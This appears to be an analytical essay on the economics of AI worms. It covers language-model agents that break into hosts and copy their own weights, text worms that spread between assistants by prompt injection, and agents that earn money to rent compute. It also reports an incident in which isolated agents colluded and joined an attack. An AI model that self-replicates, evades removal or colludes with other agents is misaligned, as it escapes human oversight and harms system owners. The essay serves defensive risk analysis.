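Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They planted at least one weakness on each machine, started the worm from a single attacking computer and let it run for seven days without human help. They did this 15 times. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor.

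On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 hosts, or 70 percent, and copied itself to 20.4. The paper describes the first figure as 73.8 percent of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified. The chain of copies was about five generations long on average, and seven at most.

Most single attempts failed. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy, and gets about 37 percent for a full attack. The worm did better than that over a week because its copies retried hosts that other copies had failed to enter. With a 37 percent chance per try, three independent tries would succeed at least once 75 percent of the time, but each extra try uses more processor time.

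Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published instructions, the worm took full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts. To exploit a new flaw, its maker would only have to supply newly published instructions, rather than write new code as the maker of an ordinary worm does. This would reduce the recurring part of the fixed cost.

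The test conditions favored the worm. Every host was vulnerable and could contact every other host, and no security software acted against the worm. Guan and colleagues say their results don't measure how well the worm would find a few weak machines among many well-protected ones.

### Who supplied the computing

Guan and colleagues' zero-cost claim depends on stolen compute, but in the main runs the researchers supplied the computing power. All 15 runs drew on a shared pool of 30 graphics processors, an average of two per run. Five of the 33 hosts represented machines with their own graphics processors but had none during these runs, so capturing one gave the worm no extra computing power. The researchers had too few processors to equip 15 networks at once, and they acknowledge that a worm starting with a single processor might have spread more slowly.

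The number of infected hosts rose roughly linearly at first, then leveled off. A fixed supply of computing power would produce that pattern, whereas a worm that gained computing power as it spread should have accelerated early on. However, a network of 33 machines is too small for this result to be conclusive.

Guan and colleagues also write that the worm has no single point of failure, since its copies can switch to another processor when they lose one. The main runs didn't test this either. Each copy passed its requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first attacking machine, so disconnecting that machine would presumably have stopped all the copies.

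The researchers tested the missing step separately by fitting the five hosts with real processors, giving the worm the administrator passwords and asking it to install its model. It installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent), compared with 30 of 32 when the copy relied on a model elsewhere. The failures were mostly ordinary software problems, and Guan and colleagues expect better preparation to prevent many of them.

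Together, the two tests give a rough check on the zero-cost claim. If the 20.4 hosts the worm reached were a typical mix, about three would have had a processor, and the worm would have installed its model on about two of those within a week, matching the number the researchers had provided. The claim is therefore plausible for a network this weak, but this is an inference from separate tests, and no run showed the worm supplying its own computing power.

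The main runs also suggest how much computing each target takes. Two processors for seven days is 336 processor-hours, or about 16 for each host that received a copy. The processors may have been idle some of the time, so the true need may be lower.

### Copying the model from server to server

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a model and its control software there, and start the model, all as one continuous task. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The results below exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part.

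| Attacking model | Model it copied | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
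| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Refusals were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Leaving refusals out makes sense for the Qwen models, since anyone who has an open-weight model can train them away. It makes less sense for Claude and GPT, which run on their makers' servers.

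Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate would not carry over to later generations. The agent had no access to Claude's weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B, and the next attack would succeed at Qwen's rate. An attacker who started with Opus 4.6 would make the first infections more reliable, but R would stay the same.

To keep R above one at a success rate of 33 percent, each copy has to attack more than three suitable machines before the owner of the computer it runs on removes it. At 19 percent, each copy has to attack more than five. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked a second server, 9 percent of attempts succeeded. At a third server 6 percent did, and at that rate each copy would need about 16 attempts. The later servers had different weaknesses, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean the copies were worse than the original.

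Installing the model was often harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the server every time but left a working copy in only 16 percent of attempts. The gap is partly due to the targets, each of which had one simple weakness and no defenses. A conventional worm installs itself with almost no trouble because it only has to send a small file and run it.

Sending the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. The victims pay for the bandwidth. In a minority of the successful runs, the agent instead downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, which then pays part of the cost, as npm does with package worms.

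In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, with no human help after the first instruction. Air and colleagues had given each server a suitable processor and a security weakness, and had arranged for each copy to find the next server at a known address. If every hop had the 33 percent chance of success that they measured on their first test server, about one chain in 27 would complete all three. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

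Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with suitable processors. Their experiment did not test this step.

### How fast stolen processors can multiply

The importance of this bottleneck depends on two quantities. Let g be the processor-hours a worm spends for each new host, including failed attempts, and let f be the share of new hosts that add a usable processor. One processor then reaches 1/g hosts an hour and gains f/g new processors. The worm's computing grows exponentially at that rate, and it doubles in

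g·ln 2/f hours

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Some examples follow:

| Processor-hours per new host (g) | Every new host adds a processor | 10% do | 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 hours | 21 hours | 9 days |
| 10 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 16 | 11 hours | 5 days | 46 days |

The first row roughly matches Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade experiment, with one hour per attempt and a third of attempts succeeding. Every server there had a suitable processor. The middle row is illustrative. The last row uses the Toronto figure for f, which was about 10 percent because about 15 percent of the hosts represented machines with suitable processors and the worm could install its model on 68.8 percent of those.

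Starting from one processor with g at 10, a worm would need about 48 days to reach a million hosts if f were 10 percent, and more than a year if f were 1 percent. Unlike Slammer, such a worm would give defenders time to react, unless the attacker bought or rented many processors at the start.

Owners will also find the worm and remove it. If a processor stays under the worm's control for L hours on average, it reaches L/g hosts and adds f·L/g new processors. If this reproduction number is below one, the worm's computing power shrinks. If an owner is equally likely to notice the worm on any day, the 14-day median detection time in *M-Trends 2026* implies that L is about 20 days, or 485 hours. With g at 10, each stolen processor would then add nearly five others when f is 10 percent, but only about half of one when f is 1 percent. The worm could therefore grow among research laboratories, where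 f is higher, but die out among ordinary offices.

Well-protected machines slow the worm because it spends time on them without infecting them. Slammer's wasted probes cost its maker nothing, but Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine, g would rise tenfold and so would the doubling time. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a quick scan could rule out some of the machines the worm can't infect.

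Other factors also lower g. In one run, which Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, they had accidentally packaged the network's management passwords with the worm. The copies shared the passwords and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop all the copies but missed one, which started a second wave. Better models would also reduce failed attempts. Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent between models that Anthropic released nine months apart.

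Ordinary machines that can't run the model can still help the worm find machines that can. In Guan and colleagues' design, an infected camera sends its questions to a machine that runs the model, and the camera may be able to reach computers that the other machine can't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows how two classes of host can together sustain a spread that neither would sustain alone. Suppose each infected machine that can run the model infects, on average, 0.6 others like it and four ordinary machines, while each infected ordinary machine infects 0.4 other ordinary machines and 0.1 machines that can run the model. The infection would fade in either group alone, but with both groups it grows by about 14 percent per generation. In Matsuoka's own example, which concerns AI agents, the growth is 9 percent, and isolating the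 agents and protecting their stored data makes infections decline rapidly instead.

Because of this bottleneck, defenders can also save money by patching only machines with suitable processors. Suppose 1 million of 10 million vulnerable machines have them. At $5 a machine, patching 90 percent of that million would cost $4.5 million, while patching all 10 million would cost $50 million. The cheaper option would cut f from 10 percent to about 1 percent and lengthen the doubling time from 3 days to about 26. With the detection time above, the worm would then lose processors faster than it could replace them. The 9 million machines without suitable processors would remain vulnerable to attackers who supply their own computing power.

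### How many suitable machines can a worm reach?

There seems to be no published count of machines that have a suitable processor and that an AI worm could enter. Guan and colleagues estimate, mainly from revenue and reported prices, that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center processors over four years. Dividing $472 billion of revenue by $25,000 to $40,000 a chip gives 12 to 19 million, though some of that revenue came from networking equipment. Many of these chips sit several to a server in data centers with professional security staff, so the total is a poor guide to how many machines a worm could use.

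Most counts of AI software left open to the Internet concern Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 public hosts in September 2025, 1,500 of which answered at least one test question. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys that The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) put the figure at over 300,000, citing the security company Cyera. Use of Ollama may have grown, but the counting methods also differ. SentinelLABS combined millions of observations, so its total may include hosts that were online only briefly.

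These counts don't include the hosts' hardware. A blogger writing as insecurestack sampled 254 open hosts in the European Union for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. Two of the three most popular models there were small enough for an ordinary computer. Thirty installed models used number formats that the blogger associates with recent data-center chips. If each was on a different host, those hosts would make up 12 percent of the sample, and the same share of SentinelLABS's count would be about 21,000 machines. But other hardware can often run models in these formats too. If only 1 percent of the hosts had such chips, the total would be fewer than 2,000 machines.

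An open Ollama host can also respond to a stranger's prompts without a break-in, as 1,500 did for Censys. A worm might use such a host's computing power without copying a model to it. But the models on these hosts may be too weak to help, and the owner can cut off the worm's access by closing the connection.

Self-spreading attacks have already reached expensive processors outside the laboratory. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes a campaign that took over servers running Ray, a program that distributes AI work across many machines, and used them to spread further. More than 200,000 Ray servers were open to the Internet. Oligo had confirmed only some of them as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to catch attackers. Clusters with expensive graphics processors were among the worst affected, according to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025).

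A worm that attacks only software of this kind would have a much higher f than one that attacks every computer in an office, but it would also run out of hosts sooner. An attacker could start with AI servers to collect processors and then attack ordinary machines, but nobody has reported an AI worm doing this.

### What else the attacker could do with a stolen processor

eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that the ShadowRay attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Their choice suggests an opportunity cost that the zero-cost claim leaves out, since a stolen processor can't earn money or attack a second machine while it is attacking the first.

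Suppose an attacker could make 20 cents from each stolen processor-hour, well below the $1 to $2 that Air and colleagues give as the rental price of a suitable processor. With g at 10, each new host would cost $2 in lost income, about four times what WannaCry earned from the average machine. Even though the attacker pays nothing for the processors, they would earn more by skipping any target worth less than $2.

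A target may also be worth attacking for its computing. In this example, a stolen processor that lasts 485 hours brings in $97. If one new host in ten has a processor, the average host adds $9.70 of computing, which more than covers the $2 cost of spreading to it. If only one in 100 has one, the average host adds 97 cents, and spreading for computing loses money. Changing the hourly income doesn't change either result, because it changes the cost and the benefit in the same proportion. Spreading pays for itself when f·L, the average processor hours gained per new host, is greater than g, the processor hours spent to gain that host. The worm's computing keeps growing under the same condition.

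An attacker who only wants to destroy things may not care about lost mining income, but the delay still matters. Every hour spent on a well-defended machine leaves other machines untouched while their owners learn about the attack.

Stolen accounts could loosen the limit, because many infected machines hold keys to commercial AI services or cloud computing that a worm could use to run a model at the victim's expense. Guan and colleagues left this out to show that their worm didn't depend on any company. They call AI companies' safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs its own model. But those controls would matter for a worm that used stolen keys, since the company could notice the traffic and cancel the key. Many accounts also have spending limits.

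The number of suitable machines may also grow. Guan and colleagues expect more consumer devices to run language models, and Air and colleagues note that the two Qwen3.6 models are small enough to run on the most powerful home graphics cards. If a typical laptop could run a capable enough model, f would approach 100 percent and the bottleneck would largely disappear.

### Worms made of text

One kind of AI worm already avoids having to install a model, because its hosts come with one. Many people now run AI assistants that read messages and can also change files, run programs and write to other assistants. Such an assistant may mistake part of a message for an instruction. If it then saves that text and passes it on as instructed, the text is a replicator and the assistant is its host. The worm needs to send only a few paragraphs, and whoever runs each assistant pays for the inference.

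In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant program with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 2,250 trials on a private test system with five models. In 63 percent of trials, the assistant saved the text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The rate ranged from 40 percent for the most resistant model to 84 percent for the least resistant.

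They also let the text travel along chains of up to five assistants. When the assistants passed on a fixed copy, it travelled more than four hops on average. When each assistant had to write the text out again, the wording drifted, the instructions became vaguer, and the average fell to three. This doesn't usually happen with ordinary worms, because a computer copies a file exactly.

Zhang and colleagues then estimate how fast such a worm would spread if each infected assistant met five others in every round of conversation. Multiplying five by the success rates gives between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per round. They label this figure R₀, the usual symbol for a reproduction number, but it covers only one round. An infected assistant keeps spreading the text until someone cleans it. If owners clean 5 percent of infected assistants per round, the calculated reproduction number is between 21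 and 32. If they clean half per round and each assistant meets only one other, the number drops below one at the average success rate.

The result depends heavily on the number of contacts, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their success rates also allow up to three attempts on each assistant, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The first attempt succeeded 46 percent of the time on average. With five contacts, that still gives 2.3 new infections per round, so repeated attempts affect how fast the worm spreads more than whether it spreads. The assumption that assistants regularly talk to several strangers is more doubtful, since many people use theirs alone.

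Zha and Wang (2026) report in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that a text worm spread between different assistant programs over three hops without adaptation. They have postponed publishing detailed measurements, so the result is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their worm for a second program, Hermes Agent. It succeeded there 57 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the closest equivalent on OpenClaw. Hermes Agent's extra safety checks appear to have contributed to the lower rate. These are all laboratory results, and Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, distinguishes such tests from uncontrolled spread on the public Internet.

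If text worms spread in the wild, they would fit the zero-cost argument better than the Toronto worm does. The attacker would pay for the first few messages, and two victims would pay for each later conversation. An owner who pays for each request may notice a sudden rise in the bill, which could expose the worm. An assistant that reaches its spending limit stops spreading the text until the owner pays for more.

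The argument's other half, that defenders have to pay for each host, looks weaker for text worms. OpenClaw already includes an isolation setting that completely stopped the worm in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary protections switched on. OpenClaw's developers could turn the setting on by default in a single release, although owners who rely on the permissions it removes might turn it back off. Model providers can also make their models more resistant for all customers at once. Most of the cost of defense would then be shared across hosts, even though each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

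## What does each target cost when the attacker pays for the AI agents' computing?

An attacker who can't steal enough processors can rent them or pay an AI company to use its models. Copying an agent is still nearly free. One model loaded on a server can run several agents at once, so starting another may take only a few paragraphs of instructions. But the attacker pays for the processor time each agent uses, and the thousandth agent has to read files, try commands and correct its mistakes just as the first did.

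Suppose a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, an attempt on one machine takes an hour, and one attempt in three succeeds. Each success then costs $6, and a million successes cost $6 million. Air and colleagues reported numbers close to these. The $1 million worm from the earlier examples could reach the same million machines for $1 million, and another million machines at no extra cost.

At $6 per target for the attacker and $5 per machine for installation, the defenders' total cost now approaches only about 0.8 times the attacker's as the number of machines grows. Attacking all 10 million machines would cost $60 million, while patching them would cost $50.5 million.

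### What an hour of attacking costs

The $2 pays for one processor running an open-weight model. Agents that use commercial models can cost much more. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ARTEMIS, which directs several AI agents at once, against penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their systems and report weaknesses. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour and another $59. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour.

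The table applies each hourly price to the same task, with one hour per attempt and one success in three:

| Who or what does the work | Price per hour | Cost per success | Cost of a million successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a rented processor | $2 | $6 | $6 million |
| ARTEMIS, cheaper version | $18.21 | $55 | $55 million |
| ARTEMIS, more expensive version | $59 | $177 | $177 million |
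| Salaried penetration tester | $60 | $180 | $180 million |
| Junior tester hired by the hour | $150 | $450 | $450 million |

Actual speed and success rates differ from row to row, a criminal may work for less than a professional tester, and the salary leaves out benefits and equipment. Still, the range is wide enough to affect who is worth attacking. An attacker paying $450 per success can ignore anyone worth less than that to him, which is the protection Herley described for people of ordinary means. At $6, that protection covers far fewer people. But WannaCry earned only 48 cents a machine, so an attacker renting agents at $6 per success would have to earn much more from each victim or choose victims more carefully.

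The $150 fee comes from *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), which tested AI agents on GOAD, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8, using specialized control software, found 31 confirmed weaknesses for $112.40. A junior tester would need roughly 8 to 16 hours to cover the same network, costing $1,200 to $2,400. The paper presents this comparison as illustrative, since a person also exercises judgment and advises the client on repairs.

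An earlier test on GOAD cost less. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of the network's five machines for about $28.50, or roughly $7 each. That is close to the $6 in the example, but it probably underestimates the cost for ordinary networks. GOAD's designers deliberately included weaknesses to find, and the researchers didn't pay to choose a target.

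### Paying for failures

The simple example assumes that failed and successful attempts cost the same. In practice, failures often cost more, because an agent stops soon after it succeeds but otherwise keeps trying. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) measured both costs on a set of practice hacking tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5, a successful attempt cost an average of 15 cents and a failed one about 51 cents. With the newer GPT-5.5, a success cost about 44 cents and a failure $3.47, about eight times as much.

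If a successful attempt costs s, a failed one costs f, and the chance of success is p, the average cost of each success is

s + f·(1−p)/p

because an attacker pays for (1−p)/p failures, on average, for every success. With the GPT-5.5 prices, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average cost per success |
|---|---|
| 50% | $3.91 |
| 10% | $31.70 |
| 1% | $344 |
| 0.1% | $3,471 |

When few attempts succeed, the attacker spends nearly all his money on the ones that fail. The 44 cents he spends on a successful attempt is therefore only a small fraction of what it costs him to break into a machine.

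Xiao, Killian and colleagues found the same thing in a project with Anthropic on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain. Each run cost $1.22, and the whole search cost $3,476 and found two usable flaws. That is $1,738 per flaw, because most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

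The two flaws would have brought in $3,694, for an average profit of $109 each. If the agent had missed the larger one, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost about $2,300. The larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money.

The $3,476 doesn't include the researchers' work or the cost of turning stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. It is also lower because Xiao and colleagues selected their targets carefully. They started with more than 9.4 million contracts and kept only those that traded a certain kind of token, had public source code, and had at least $1,000 available in the markets for that token. Running the agent on all 9.4 million at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. An attacker can avoid most of that bill because checking how much money a contract can yield takes almost no computing, but this works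 only where a target's value is visible from outside.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take $35 million in a simulated test of 12 contracts. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $109 per flaw, because real attackers had already exploited all 12 contracts, so the test left out the cost of finding them among millions of others. The model also had up to eight attempts at each contract, and the paper gives no running cost.

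Newer models can make an attack cheaper or more expensive. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude. But the same amount of text can cost more to process with a newer model. On GOAD, the cost per confirmed weakness rose from $2.68 with Opus 4.6 to $3.63 with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 found four more weaknesses and cost $40 more in total, or about $10 for each additional weakness.

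### What Anthropic paid to find and exploit flaws

The costs that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview are mostly for work that an attacker would do once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the original account of the search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The search's thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

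They also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. These runs found several important flaws, but a flaw isn't always enough for an attack. The FFmpeg flaw they describe in detail would be hard to exploit, and the OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

Turning a known flaw into a working exploit cost less than $1,000 in one case and less than $2,000 in another. Both exploits used Linux flaws already found and patched by people. Each gives full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine, so neither would let a worm in from outside. The model attempted 40 such exploits, and more than half worked. If failures cost as much as successes, the average cost per working exploit would be less than twice the cost of one attempt.

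The model did worse with remote attacks on Linux and hadn't produced a working one after several thousand scans. At the OpenBSD average of at most $20 a run, 3,000 scans would cost up to $60,000. The model did write a complete remote attack on another operating system, FreeBSD, but Carlini and colleagues give no price for it.

All these figures leave out human work. Anthropic hired security professionals to check each report by hand before sending it to the software's maintainers. An attacker could check fewer reports, since he needs only one flaw that works, and wouldn't have to help anyone fix it. The figures also reflect what Anthropic would charge for the computing. It wasn't selling general access to Mythos Preview, so most attackers couldn't have bought the same search.

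Suppose an attacker could still find a suitable flaw for $20,000 and write the exploit for $2,000. An ordinary worm that used it on a million machines would cost about 2 cents per machine. Running an AI agent against each machine, at $6 per success, would cost more than the worm's $22,000 total after about 3,700 successes. The attacker would therefore spend less by using AI only to build the worm. Paying for an agent on every target makes sense mainly when the targets don't share a flaw, or when each one is valuable enough to attack individually.

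### Agents that earn their own running costs

The attacker wouldn't have to keep paying if the agents earned enough to rent their own processors. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described how agents outside anyone's control might make money, perhaps through online fraud, and rent computing for more copies. METR estimated that capturing 5 percent of business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. At $2 an hour per processor, $100 million would rent about 5,700 processors for a full year.

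Whether the population grows depends on what each copy earns. Let y be a copy's income per hour, r its running cost per hour, and k the cost of setting up another copy, including opening an account and passing identity checks. A copy has to run for k/(y−r) hours to pay for a new one. If companies or police shut copies down after an average of L hours, each copy pays for

(y−r)·L/k

new ones, and the population grows only if this number is above one. It works like the reproduction number of a worm, with profit taking the place of infection.

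The following examples assume a running cost of $2 an hour and a setup cost of $500:

| Income per hour | Time to pay for another copy | Doubling time if nobody shuts copies down |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Never | The population shrinks |
| $2.10 | About 7 months | 144 days |
| $3 | 3 weeks | 14 days |
| $12 | 2 days | 35 hours |

A small profit is therefore not enough if copies don't last long. The smart-contract agent earned about 6 percent more than it cost. At that margin, a copy that costs $2 an hour to run would take more than five months to save $500.

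Each copy would also tend to earn less as the agents multiplied. A second copy of the smart-contract agent, scanning the same 2,849 contracts the next day, would have cost another $3,476 and probably found little new. Human thieves also compete for the same money. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. A population of agents that lives on theft should therefore stop growing when another copy would earn less than its computing costs, unless the agents find new ways to earn.

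The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills such agents would need, including passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

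Those tests were separate and simplified, whereas a real agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely and had no evidence of models trying to replicate without instructions. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, and the 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues suggests that installation has since become easier. But neither the report nor the experiment measured whether an agent could earn more than it spent, so METR's central condition remains untested.

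METR reported that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that large numbers of agents can act together, but it doesn't show whether they could earn enough to pay for their own computing, because OpenAI was paying for it.

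### When the cost per target favors the defender

An attacker who pays for inference on every target is at a disadvantage against a defender who can protect all the targets at once. Suppose a company with 10 million customers makes one change to its login system that cuts the attacker's success rate on every account from one in three to one in 30. At $2 an attempt, the average cost of each success rises from $6 to $60.

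The same change would cost the maker of an ordinary worm nothing per target unless it pushed R below one. When the attacker rents agents, defenders can raise the attacker's costs without reaching that threshold.

Checking a shared program is somewhat less one-sided. A software company might spend $20,000 on an AI search, find a flaw before release and protect 10 million users for a fifth of a cent each. But an attacker can search the same program for the same $20,000, and if he finds a flaw first, he can use it against every user. Both sides then have a fixed cost, and the result depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly users install the repair. The defender has the clearest advantage when the attacker has to work out each target's passwords and settings, and a single change can make that work harder everywhere.

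Organizations also have systems of their own that no software company can check for them. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, argues that the price of running the most capable models could keep defenders from examining everything they own, while attackers can still afford to examine part of it. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a similar argument, but Irregular sells security services and gives no cost figures.

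Suppose an organization has 1,000 systems, ten of which have a weakness that an agent would recognize, and examining each system costs $100. Examining all 1,000 would cost the organization $100,000. An attacker who picked systems at random would find a weak one after about 91 tries on average, for $9,100. This supports CNAS's argument, since the attacker needs only one weakness and the organization has to find all ten.

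But the organization can raise the attacker's costs without repairing every weakness. If it finds and repairs nine of the ten weaknesses, he needs about 500 tries on average to find the last one, which costs him $50,000. He may also pay more per try than the organization does, because it can give its own agents passwords and source code. However, the organization has to examine its systems again whenever they change, and he can wait for a change that introduces a new weakness.

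Cheaper inference would cut costs for both sides. If the price of an examination fell from $100 to $1, the organization could check all 1,000 systems every month for $12,000 a year, and the attacker could find the last weak one for about $500. Which side gains more depends on whether the organization checks more often as the price falls. A small company with nobody to run the checks or fix the problems found would still be exposed, and attacking it would cost one-hundredth as much.
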